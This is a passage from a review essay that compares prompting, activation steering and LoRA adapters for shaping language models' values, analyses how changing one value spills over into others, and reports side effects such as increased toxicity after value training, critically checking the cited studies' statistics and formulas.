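The example answers suggest what the vector does. In one scenario, an employee asks how to get at sensitive customer data undetected to speed up a project. With the prompt alone, Mistral refuses and points to the proper channels. With steering as well, it also suggests system improvements and new workflows, so the judge counts the answer as complying with innovation. In all three models, steering most often corrected failures on innovation, which was also the value they had neglected most. Mittal and colleagues picked the examples by hand, though, and steering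 made other answers worse. In Qwen, it fixed 77 scenarios that had failed with the prompt alone and broke 59 that had passed.

The vector may represent something like "cover every item on the list" rather than any particular value, because it averages over all the values and the pairs contrast a complete list with one that is missing an item. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that vectors built with value prompts also captured obedience. One could test this interpretation by giving the model a list of requirements unrelated to values, such as topics an email must mention, and checking whether the vector makes it cover more of them.

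A general tendency of this kind should also need little data. With only a quarter of the pairs, about 100 for Qwen and 200 for Mistral, combining steering with the prompt still did slightly better than the prompt alone. Adding the remaining pairs brought no consistent improvement.

The LoRA results are weak, but the training data was weak too. Mittal and colleagues trained each model on 1,754 to 2,110 of its own answers that already complied with every relevant value. Compared with unmodified models run under identical settings, compliance rose by 2.0 points in Qwen and 3.0 in Phi, and fell by 1.9 in Mistral. Only the change in Phi was significant. They did not combine LoRA with the prompt.

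### Matching one person's priorities

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested that combination on a task where the values conflict. They wanted a model's advice to reflect a particular person's priorities, and used 152 varied value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each question, the method first picks two values. A classifier rates the relevance of each of 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value, measured relative to their own average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone scores +1.5 on tradition, +1.2 on achievement, +0.8 on self-direction and +0.1 on caring. If tradition is irrelevant to the residency question and the other three values are fully relevant, the products are 0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The method therefore selects achievement and self-direction, although tradition is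 the person's strongest value.

The prompt tells the model to favour the two selected values and names up to two relevant values that matter less to the person than average. Steering adds the two value vectors in the middle layers. The LoRA version combines two adapters, each trained with DPO on about 137 pairs of advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two values because additional vectors tended to weaken one another's effects and risked making the text less coherent.

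They then compared the person's ranking of the relevant values with the ranking a judge found in the advice. A rank agreement of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. A second judge rated how well the reasoning supported the recommendation, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Rank agreement | Judged reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
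| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt with selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA and prompt with selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details did not help here, and a complete profile helped less than a few well-chosen values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to selecting relevant values, but the part of the prompt about lower-priority values seems to matter at least as much. When they removed it in a smaller test, agreement fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile. Telling the model which values matter less may therefore account for most of the advantage. For someone who ranks achievement above duty to neighbours, a model that promotes achievement but still emphasises that duty has the order wrong.

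The prompt, the vectors and the adapters did about equally well alone. Combining the prompt with steering or LoRA helped much more clearly than in the workplace study. Steering added 0.11 over the prompt alone and LoRA added 0.15, both statistically significant. This may be because of the training pairs, which contrasted two answers to the same conflict. The vectors and adapters therefore learned a trade-off, which the test also measured. The gains might be smaller on questions from real users.

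Ratings of the reasoning fell as the advice became more personal, but human ratings fell less than the automatic judge's. Between the unmodified model and LoRA with the prompt, the judge's average fell by 0.56 points, from 3.97 to 3.41, whereas human ratings fell by 0.22, from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalises self-interested advice instead of bad logic. Even with the prompt alone, the judge rated advice based on personal values such as achievement at 3.68, compared with 3.86 for advice based on social values such as caring.

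Steering combined with the prompt had the lowest score, and the human raters did not see any of its answers. Some of the drop in score looks justified. In the residency example, the steered answer warns that taking the residency might mean missing the chance to create something with real impact, then recommends the residency for that same kind of reason.

### Power and achievement

Advice matched some people much better than others. With LoRA and the prompt, agreement was 0.61 for people who cared most about protecting nature, but only 0.43 for those who cared most about achievement and 0.41 for those who cared most about having power over others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that achievement and power, the self-enhancement values, are the hardest to steer towards, probably because training has made the model considerate and cautious by default.

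That is true of where the answers end up, but less true of how far they move. For people who cared most about power over others, agreement rose by 0.45, compared with 0.37 for those who put nature first, but it started at only −0.04, so the model had further to go. Achievement shows resistance more clearly, since agreement started at 0.11 and rose by only 0.32. In both cases, an ambitious person gets advice that fits them less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also matched people with personal priorities less well than those with social ones (0.330 against 0.375 with the prompt), so the problem is not limited to small open-weight models.

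### How strongly a prompt can express a value

Even a very simple prompt can have a large effect. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) asked a 13-billion-parameter model without safety training to continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response, and the other asked for one that "aligns with the value". Replies scored higher for adding or keeping the value, and lower for losing it or staying neutral. With the second prompt, the average score across Schwartz's ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-direction improved most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The differences between individual values are uncertain because the automatic classifier used to detect them was only moderately accurate (an F1 of 0.66).

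A user may want only a little more of a value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of control in *VALUEFLOW* with prompts that describe a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. They used ten models, including GPT-4.1 and open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, so their results mostly concern larger models than the rest of this research.

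Kim and colleagues also needed to measure how strongly an answer supports or opposes a value. When several models rated the same texts directly, their ratings conflicted on whether the text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. The researchers therefore had a judge rank each answer among reference texts of known strength, and converted its position into a score from −10 to 10.

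Prompts shifted some models much more than others. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-3-27B and GLM-4-32B shifted most in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted least, especially when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism. One question was whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a personal luxury. When the models were told to answer as someone who rejects the well-being of people close to them, Gemini chose to keep the money, Phi-4 suggested splitting it, and Claude declined to take on the role.

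Steering also worked better on some values than on others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security mostly moved down because it started high. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is better at lowering a value than raising it.

When a prompt asked for a lot of one value and a little of a similar one, models expressed roughly that mixture. Opposed values competed. When the prompt asked models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one dropped sharply, while the other fell less or even rose slightly. With five values at once, the most strongly requested value dominated the answer, and asking models to reject a value usually only weakened it.

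Kim and colleagues also targeted some values by combining others. For example, they asked for caring and dependability instead of benevolence. The table compares the target value's scores under this method with its scores when they asked for it directly. For face (reputation) and humility, they aimed for a moderate level.

| Target | Built from | Rejected, directly | Rejected, built | Favoured, directly | Favoured, built |
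|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Obeying rules, not upsetting others | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

Most of the pairs are close, but conformity is an exception. Models told to reject conformity still scored 4.7 in its favour, whereas models told to reject its two components scored −1.7. The prompts described each value in a phrase instead of naming it, so the word "conformity" did not cause the difference. The two components may be more concrete and so easier for a model to reject. Abbo and Belpaeme similarly suggest that their own result was weak because conformity is abstract or depends on the social context. A prompt meant to reduce conformity would probably work better if it described specific conduct.

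### What a vector or an adapter adds to a good prompt

Steering seems to add less when the model already follows the prompt well. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, the prompt alone reached 0.541 agreement, far above Llama's 0.372. Adding steering raised this only to 0.543 and lowered judged reasoning from 3.49 to 2.74. They had tuned the steering less carefully for this model, so a better set-up might do more. But Phi-3.5-mini also fits the pattern, since the prompt alone did nothing for it and it gained the most from combining the two.

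LoRA was more dependable. Adding the adapters to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 0.541 to 0.593, though its judged reasoning fell slightly, from 3.49 to 3.30. Without the prompt, the adapters reached only 0.249. Each value needs its own trained adapter, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results are the best evidence that light fine-tuning can add to what a good prompt achieves.

Outside the study of values, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also finds that prompting beats activation steering overall. Steering can match prompting or do better when the request is broad, but it falls further behind as the request becomes more specific. For example, it is a broad request to favour achievement in general, and a more specific one to weigh achievement against a duty to three particular neighbours. More elaborate steering may narrow the gap. In one set of tests in *Steer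 Like the LLM*, vectors trained to imitate the effect of a prompt beat the prompt itself in three of four models.

Vectors and adapters might have a clearer advantage over prompts in long conversations. Kim and colleagues put a value instruction in only the first of 100 turns and found that its effect on benevolence gradually faded in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. A vector acts on every new token and an adapter stays in place, so neither relies on an old message. But repeating the instruction would be simpler, and these studies did not compare that with using a vector or adapter.

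A developer can sensibly start by naming the few values relevant to the question in the prompt and specifying which ones should take lower priority. An adapter is worth adding if the prompt isn't enough and there are good examples to train it on. A vector takes fewer resources to build, but its benefit over a good prompt ranged from almost nothing to 12 points of compliance, so developers need to test it on their particular model and check the quality of the reasoning as well as the values.

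## How changing one value moves the others

An intervention aimed at one value usually moves others too, and in Mittal and colleagues' tests the others typically moved further than the target. Researchers interpret this spillover in two ways. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) treat it as a loss of precision, so they count every change the developer didn't ask for against the intervention, even a welcome one.

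Abootorabi and colleagues see spillover as a possible sign that a value vector captures what the value means. People who care a lot about achievement often care about power as well. If a vector raised achievement without changing any other value, it might only be making the model pick answers that mention success.

On this second view, spillover should follow the Schwartz circle, so that values next to the target rise with it and values opposite it fall. If spillover is only imprecision, there is less reason to expect that pattern.

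### Predicting similarity from the circle

Each question in the data for this test has two answers, one that expresses a value and one that avoids appealing to it. Most of the questions come from arguments about public issues, which annotators had labelled with one or more of the 20 values. A language model wrote the answers that avoid the value, which dispute the argument on grounds such as cost or existing rules. In a manual check of 100 of these answers, 89 were valid.

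Abootorabi and colleagues sampled 200 pairs for each value and kept a tenth for testing. They built vectors with seven methods and recorded the average change each method made to the activations, so that the results could be compared. They then subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one. The subtraction matters because vectors can share one large general direction, as Mittal and colleagues' first set did, and still differ in small ways that follow the circle.

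They placed the 20 values at 18° intervals around the circle. Two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, have a predicted similarity of cos(k × 18°). The table gives the predicted similarities for achievement.

| Steps from achievement | Value | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power over people | 18° | 0.95 |
| 5 | Security of society | 90° | 0 |
| 10 | Dependability towards people close to oneself | 180° | −1 |

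Schwartz's theory gives the order of the values but doesn't require them to be equally spaced, so the exact numbers are a simplification. The main score depends less on these numbers because it is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of similarity among the 190 pairs of vectors.

### Activation differences and optimised vectors

Four of the seven methods start from how the model's activations differ between the two kinds of answer. Contrastive addition uses the average difference directly. SAS computes a similar difference among the features of a sparse autoencoder. SphericalSteer rotates the activations towards the average difference without changing their size. ODESteer trains a classifier on the activations and moves them in many small steps towards the side of the value-expressing answers.

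The other three methods choose a vector based on its effect on the output. OPT adjusts the vector until the model gives the wanted answer a high probability and the other answer a low one. BiPO does much the same with a DPO-style loss. COLD-Steer estimates how one step of fine-tuning would change the activations.

The table shows how well each method's vectors match the circle. It also shows how much steering increased, in percentage points, how often the model picked the answer that expresses the target value. Both models had only been pretrained.

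| Method | Match, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive addition | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO (optimised) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT (optimised) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (optimised) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

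In Qwen, OPT raised the target value about as much as SphericalSteer did, but OPT's vectors had no significant relation to the circle. A likely reason is that many directions in a model's activations can change which of two answers it chooses. Optimisation can produce any of these directions, whereas an average difference has to point towards the model's representations of texts that express the value.

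In Llama, three of the four activation-difference methods gained two to three times as much as the optimised methods. The fourth, ODESteer, is the fairest comparison because it gained no more than the optimised methods. It still matched the circle fairly well, so the activation-difference methods' better match doesn't come only from stronger steering.

### How much of the match comes from shared texts

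Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The models' unsteered activations on the value-expressing answers already gave correlations of 0.22 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama, without any comparison with the other answers. Taking average differences therefore strengthens a pattern already present in those activations.

Some of that pattern may come from the labels. An argument about ambition might be labelled with both achievement and power, and so be used to build both vectors. Compatible values are the most likely to share arguments, so this overlap alone would make their vectors more similar. Mittal and colleagues' first vectors had an extreme form of this problem.

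Abootorabi and colleagues checked for this with a new sample in which about half of the texts had a single label. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for contrastive addition and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. In Llama, it fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43 for contrastive addition and from 0.42 to 0.34 for SAS. The activation-difference methods still did much better than the optimised ones. But the new sample also changed the mix of texts, and about half of them still had several labels, so it's hard to say how much of the match would remain if no texts were shared.

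Other changes to the data mattered less. Drawing a fresh sample of 200 pairs per value, or paraphrasing every question and answer, changed the scores of these two methods by at most 0.07. The two groups of methods also differed in the same way on a separate theory that divides six moral concerns into two families. Vectors from activation differences were somewhat more similar within a family than across families, while the optimised vectors showed little or no such pattern.

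The paper's p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹³, overstate the certainty of its results because they treat the 190 similarities as independent, although all of them come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the value labels, as Han and colleagues did with theirs, would be a better test. The paper also reports two scores for contrastive addition in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in a comparison of model families and 0.50 in the comparison of methods, so a gap of 0.1 between two models means little.

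### Larger models and instruction-tuned models

With contrastive addition, the match improved steadily as models in the same family got larger. It rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion in Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion in Gemma-3. Across families, size predicted the match poorly. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, slightly below Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41.

The match was weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, falling from 0.46 to 0.24 with contrastive addition, from 0.40 to 0.20 with SphericalSteer and from 0.51 to 0.33 with SAS. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model's representation of values less like the human one. They compared only one pair of models, so the effect may differ in others. It still matters in practice, because people mostly use, and want to steer, instruction-tuned models.

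### Testing every value after steering one

Similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured spillover directly in the two pretrained models. They steered a model towards one value and recorded how its accuracy changed on the test questions for each of the others, counting an answer as correct if it expressed the value being tested. Repeating this for all 20 values gives a 20 × 20 table with 380 off-diagonal entries.

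Some vectors raise nearly every score, and some values are easy to raise with any vector. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted the average of each row and column. They then multiplied each remaining entry by cos(k × 18°) and averaged the results. The resulting score is high if values near the target gain more than expected from the row and column averages, and values opposite it gain less.

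The activation-difference methods scored well on this measure, and the optimised ones scored close to zero. A second measure is based only on whether average spillover declines with distance from the target, regardless of the size of the effects, and a perfect decline scores 1. In Qwen, the activation-difference methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 and the optimised ones 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama, the activation-difference methods scored 0.43 to 0.99 and the optimised ones scored below zero, which means that spillover from the optimised vectors tended to increase with distance.

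The scores don't quite support the paper's description of this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. Suppose steering towards achievement raises power by 12 points and dependability by 4, and the average to subtract is 8 for both. The adjusted scores are then +4 and −4, so dependability looks suppressed even though it rose. Something like this could easily happen here, because the wanted answer usually supports a proposal and the other answer disputes it. A vector that made the model more supportive in general would therefore raise every value.

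The same adjustment hides how far the other values moved, which would matter most to someone who wants to change one value and nothing else. A score near zero could mean that an optimised vector moved the other values a lot in no particular pattern, or that it hardly moved them at all. In the second case, the optimised vector would be the better tool for that purpose. The average size of the unadjusted changes would show which happened. Individual entries are also noisy, because each value has only about 20 test questions (a tenth of 200 pairs) and one changed answer counts for 5 points.

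### Geometry as a predictor of spillover

Abootorabi and colleagues asked whether the match with the circle predicts orderly spillover better than the gain on the target does. Across 14 cases (seven methods on each of two models), the first spillover score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match and 0.78 with the gain. With so few cases, this difference is far too small to show that the match is the better predictor.

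The comparison is also difficult because methods that match the circle well tend to have large gains (the rank correlation is about 0.82 across the 14 cases in the table above). The first spillover score also grows with the size of the effects, which favours gain as a predictor. On another score, which uses only the order of the effects and the groups the values belong to, geometry had a larger advantage of 0.18. This is better evidence that the shape of the vectors matters in its own right, though 14 cases is a small sample.

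### Spillover as a tax

Chen and Shen's approach doesn't depend on the circle. Their data has 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries. For each of 56 specific values, GPT-4o-mini wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it. A model rates each action from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the ratings to between −1 and 1, reverse the sign for suppressing actions, and average the results into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

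They first divide the average change in each value by the size of the change in the target:

gain-normalised deviation of w = average change in w / |average change in the target|

Suppose a prompt raises security by 0.20, raises conformity by 0.05 and lowers stimulation by 0.08. Dividing the other two changes by the change in security gives deviations of 0.25 for conformity and −0.40 for stimulation. A stronger prompt that doubled all three changes would have the same deviations, so deviations are comparable across interventions of different strengths. They are unreliable when the target value barely changes. In one of the prompting experiments, security rose by only 0.02, so an accidental change of 0.02 in any other value would count as a deviation of 1.

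Averages also don't show whether two values move in the same situations. Suppose security and conformity each rise by 0.4 in two of four scenes and stay the same in the other two. Both rise by 0.2 on average, whether they rise in the same two scenes or never in the same scene. The correlation between their changes is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

Chen and Shen therefore calculate the rank correlation between the changes in every pair of values across scenes. These correlations form a 10 × 10 coupling matrix R. Each value's tax combines the entries in its row, and a single score called nVAT is meant to summarise the whole matrix:

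VAT(u) = √(Σ R²ᵤᵥ), summed over v

nVAT = √(Σ R²ᵤᵥ) / √10, summed over all u and v

A high nVAT means that the intervention tends to change values together, whether or not the combined changes are desirable. This fits the idea of a tax on precision, but nVAT does not measure the size of the spillover. For example, an intervention that lowered benevolence by the same amount in every scene would do serious damage without adding to the coupling.

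### Why the nVAT scores don't fit the formula

The published nVAT scores range from 0.09 to 0.16, which the printed formula can't produce. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the diagonal of R consists of ten 1s, which make the sum at least 10 and nVAT at least 1. The paper's heatmaps leave out the diagonal, and its calculation of nVAT presumably does too.

That leaves 90 entries. If their typical size is r, nVAT is √(90r²)/√10, or 3r. A score of 0.12 would then mean a typical correlation of only 0.04. Under the same formula, the tax on a single value should also be about 0.12, but a chart for the GPT model shows single-value taxes of roughly 0.25 to 0.55.

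Dividing by 10 instead of √10 would resolve the conflict. A score of 0.12 would then correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.13 and a typical single-value tax of about 0.38, in the middle of the chart's range. Dividing by 10 would also fit the paper's description of nVAT as an average strength of coupling, and it seems the more likely explanation. The correlations are weak either way. Even at 0.13, the change in one value accounts for less than 2% of the variation in another.

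Correlations of this size may not show any coupling. The test set contains about 80 scenes. If each scene counts as one sample, as the definitions suggest, unrelated changes would produce correlations of around 0.11 by chance, and an nVAT of about 0.11 under the second formula. Most published scores are close to that. Chen and Shen recalculated nVAT on random subsets of the scenes and found it stable, with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02, but a score produced by chance could be just as stable. Comparing two runs of the unmodified model would show how high nVAT is when nothing has changed.

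### Prompting, SFT and DPO compared

The researchers tried to raise security and to lower power, hedonism and stimulation. Their prompts defined the value and gave two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently favoured or opposed it. They prompted four models and trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT and DPO. The table shows the results for Qwen, where a positive gain is a shift in the intended direction. The SFT and DPO figures are averages over checkpoints saved during training.

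| Target | Gain: prompt with 8 examples | Gain: SFT | Gain: DPO | nVAT: prompt | nVAT: SFT | nVAT: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security raised | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Power lowered | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hedonism lowered | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Stimulation lowered | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Chen and Shen write that SFT achieves higher gains with a modest tax, while DPO has a steeper one. For power, the value they discuss in detail, their table contradicts the claim about gains. DPO's gains reached 0.125, while SFT's best was 0.029 and most of its saved versions moved in the wrong direction. The claim about SFT was already in the paper's first version, and the later figures don't support it as a general statement. SFT was clearly better for stimulation, the two were close for hedonism, and both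 lowered security when they were supposed to raise it.

DPO had a higher nVAT than SFT for power and security, by about 0.02 in each case, which is comparable to the score's standard deviation in the prompting experiments. The difference is weak evidence that DPO entangles values more than SFT does, and it comes from one small model.

Prompting did at least as well as either kind of training on nearly every target, without a consistently higher nVAT. In the other models, the gains from prompting varied much more than its nVAT. With eight examples against hedonism, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini only 0.06, but both had an nVAT of 0.13. The prompt against stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini 0.14 in the wrong direction, with an nVAT of 0.12. Such similar scores for a large change, a small one and a failed one would be odd if nVAT measured the side effects of changing a value, but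 would be expected if it were made up mostly of chance correlations.

Chen and Shen also report that conformity, tradition and security often have the highest taxes, and conclude that their measure recovers the Schwartz circle. These three values are neighbours on the circle, but the circle also predicts which pairs should move together and which should move apart, and they note that strong links often join distant values. They also claim that high-tax values show more "amplification", meaning stronger ratings after the intervention. The first version's chart of amplification plots VAT itself, so values chosen for their high VAT were bound to score higher. The final version describes amplification differently but keeps the same label on the chart's axis.

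### Values that drift without a target

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "Value Alignment Tax" for a different problem, in which learning facts disturbs a model's values and enforcing values makes it lose facts. They fine-tuned three models of different sizes on seemingly neutral material about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and the models' scores on broad cultural values shifted. Some of the spillover after fine-tuning for a value may therefore come from the training itself rather than from the change in that value. Nie and colleagues trained a copy of each model on unchanged ratings, which helps to separate these two effects.

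VISA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model, based on Qwen3-4B, to rewrite its answers. The rewriter receives a target score for all ten values rather than an instruction about one value. Training raised the similarity between the value profiles of its answers and the target profiles only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. But with this design, the developer has to state what should happen to the other nine values, as was also the case with Nie and colleagues' training data.

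### A causal graph of one model's values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to learn how changing one value affects the others in each of two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, instead of assuming the human pattern. They used 17 traits from a questionnaire benchmark, including achievement, empathy, resilience and uncertainty avoidance, so their list only partly overlaps with Schwartz's.

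The researchers varied each model's answers by asking it to play fictional people with a given job and personality type, and by amplifying single sparse-autoencoder features 100-fold. They chose the features from those most active on the words "your values" in the prompt. Combining 101 role settings (one of them empty) with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

The Peter-Clark algorithm, an established method, then turned the scores into a graph with arrows between values. It starts with a link between every pair of values and removes the link if the two vary independently, or become independent once some of the other values are held fixed. For example, it removes the link between empathy and achievement if they rise together only because both depend on resilience. It can then determine the direction of some of the remaining links. If A and B are unrelated but become related once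 C is held fixed, the arrows should run from A and B to C.

This reasoning assumes that no hidden factor affects two values at once and that the graph's arrows never form a loop. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model, because a role such as "energy manager" can change several values directly, and two compatible values may well reinforce each other. The graph is therefore safer for predicting which values change together than for explaining what causes the changes inside the model.

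Kang and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on 25 new roles and new questions. The graph predicted that when a value changed, every value reachable from it along the arrows would change too. They compared it with a reference graph that GPT-4o drew based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted a change and when it didn't.

| Model and intervention | Model's graph: predicted | Model's graph: not predicted | Reference graph: predicted | Reference graph: not predicted |
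|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, role | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B-IT, role | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama3-8B-IT, feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The models' own graphs were right more often than not, but only the result for features in Llama shows a large difference. Values that were not predicted to move still moved about half the time. This is partly because any difference in a score, up or down, counted as a change. The test used 30% of the questions for each value, which could be as few as six or seven, so one altered answer was enough.

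The values that the reference graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from people's. That may be true, but the fault could also lie in the arrows GPT-4o drew, because Schwartz's theory describes which values fit together, not which ones cause changes in others, and it doesn't include many of the 17 traits.

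### Choosing an edit with less spillover

The practical proposal is to look up a value in the graph, see which others are likely to change with it, and choose the edit accordingly. On average, a feature edit moved about 4 of the 17 values in both models, while a role moved about 15 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. A prompt that names a single value would be a fairer test of whether feature edits are more precise, because a role describes a whole person and would be expected to change many values. Kang and colleagues tried such prompts but did not report how many other values they moved. In Gemma, the prompts were less effective than feature edits at raising the target value and more effective at lowering it, while in Llama the reverse was true.

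The experiments also don't test whether using the graph to choose edits reduces spillover, only whether the graph can predict it. A developer might do just as well without any theory about which value causes which, by looking up how each feature moves each value and picking a feature that moves the target and few others. The researchers recorded how many roles moved up, moved down or stayed the same for each feature and value, and the proportions mostly held for new roles and questions. For the ten features in the paper's main table, the average similarity between the old and new proportions ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 in Gemma and from 0.82 to 0.99 in Llama.

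### What kind of spillover to expect

Abootorabi and colleagues have the strongest evidence that spillover can be orderly, but it applies to pretrained models steered with activation differences. There is much less reason to rely on the circle for the instruction-tuned models that people use. The circle matched the vectors less well in the one instruction-tuned model Abootorabi and colleagues tested. Kang and colleagues' reference graph also failed in two others, though that was a poorer test of the theory. Chen and Shen are right that a score for the target value alone can hide changes in other values, but nVAT doesn't yet provide a usable measure of those changes.

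When steering towards one value also shifts related values in an orderly way, the vector may have captured the value's meaning, or it may just be imprecise. Many test questions involve more than one value, and when achievement and power favour the same answer, a model that gives more weight to achievement will also appear to give more weight to power. Questions that involve only power would separate the two cases. For example, after steering towards achievement, one could ask the model whether a retired person should try to control how a neighbour decorates their house. Success is hardly at stake there, so if the model became more willing to say yes, the vector would also be increasing the weight given to power.

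Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wanted, so it helps to decide beforehand which changes in neighbouring values are acceptable. The next step is to measure the unadjusted change in all ten values and compare it with the difference between two runs of the original model. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the small movement in the other ratings after Nie and colleagues' survey training was spillover.

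## Side effects on safety, flattery and ability

Emergent misalignment is an extreme side effect of narrow training. Milder side effects, such as more flattery or more factual errors, can result from training data with nothing obviously wrong in it, or from steering towards a harmless target.

### Toxic text after training on arguments

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used LoRA to train a separate copy of the pretrained Llama-2 7B towards each of 154 value profiles. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with a rating of 6 for one value or group of values and 1 for everything else. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose answers were closest to the extreme profiles. As in *From Values to Opinions*, each copy learned to write arguments about social issues that fit its profile, and then to rate statements about values accordingly.

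To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 3,000 sentence openings likely to lead to toxic text and sampled ten continuations of each. An opening counted as toxic if a classifier scored at least one of its ten continuations 0.5 or higher. In a second test, they used 17,700 openings about people from disfavoured groups and counted how often the model described those people negatively.

| Training | Toxic openings | Negative descriptions |
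|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| None, but with a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Following instructions (Alpaca data) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Following instructions (Dolly data) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Correcting grammar | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Summarising dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profiles (average of 154 copies) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Value training nearly doubled the share of openings that led to toxic text, from 17.02% to 30.93%. Both figures are high partly because an opening counts if any of its ten continuations is toxic. If each continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, 18% of openings would count, and a 4% chance would give 34%. The increase in negative descriptions is weaker evidence about the effect of values, because every kind of training raised them and training on summarising dialogues raised them most.

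Of the more than 8,000 training texts, only five scored above 0.5 for toxicity and none above 0.7. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models write what a person with the given values would write, which can be harmful. But the 30.93% is an average over all the profiles, including those of people who care most about others, and putting the profiles in a prompt hardly raised toxicity.

Toxicity may also have risen because training on opinions about divisive issues makes a pretrained model write more like an online debate. In one example about a band, a value-trained copy produced a foul-mouthed forum comment, while the copies trained on other data stopped after a few words. Short continuations have less room to be toxic, so length may also explain some of the low toxicity scores. Training on the same arguments with the value labels shuffled would show how much of the rise comes from the values.

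The effect may also be smaller in larger models. In Gemma-3 1B, value training raised negative descriptions from 6.8% to 19.6%, but in Gemma-3 27B it raised them only from 16.8% to 18.0%. Choi and colleagues did not report toxicity for these two models.

### Which values went with which harms

The 154 copies also answered two sets of harmful requests, which together covered 25 categories of harm. A regression then estimated which values were associated with more harmful answers and which with fewer.

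| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, violence, terrorism, privacy violation |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
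| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | – | Financial advice, including illegal schemes |

Some of these links match research on people. For example, people who value security highly are less likely to commit tax evasion or insurance fraud. Other links probably come from the training texts. The arguments tagged with stimulation included a debate about entrapment in which both sides were strict towards criminals, and Choi and colleagues think this is why stimulation was linked to less help with illegal activity. They can't easily explain why universalism was linked to deception. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible links, of which about 12 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so any single link is best treated as a hypothesis.

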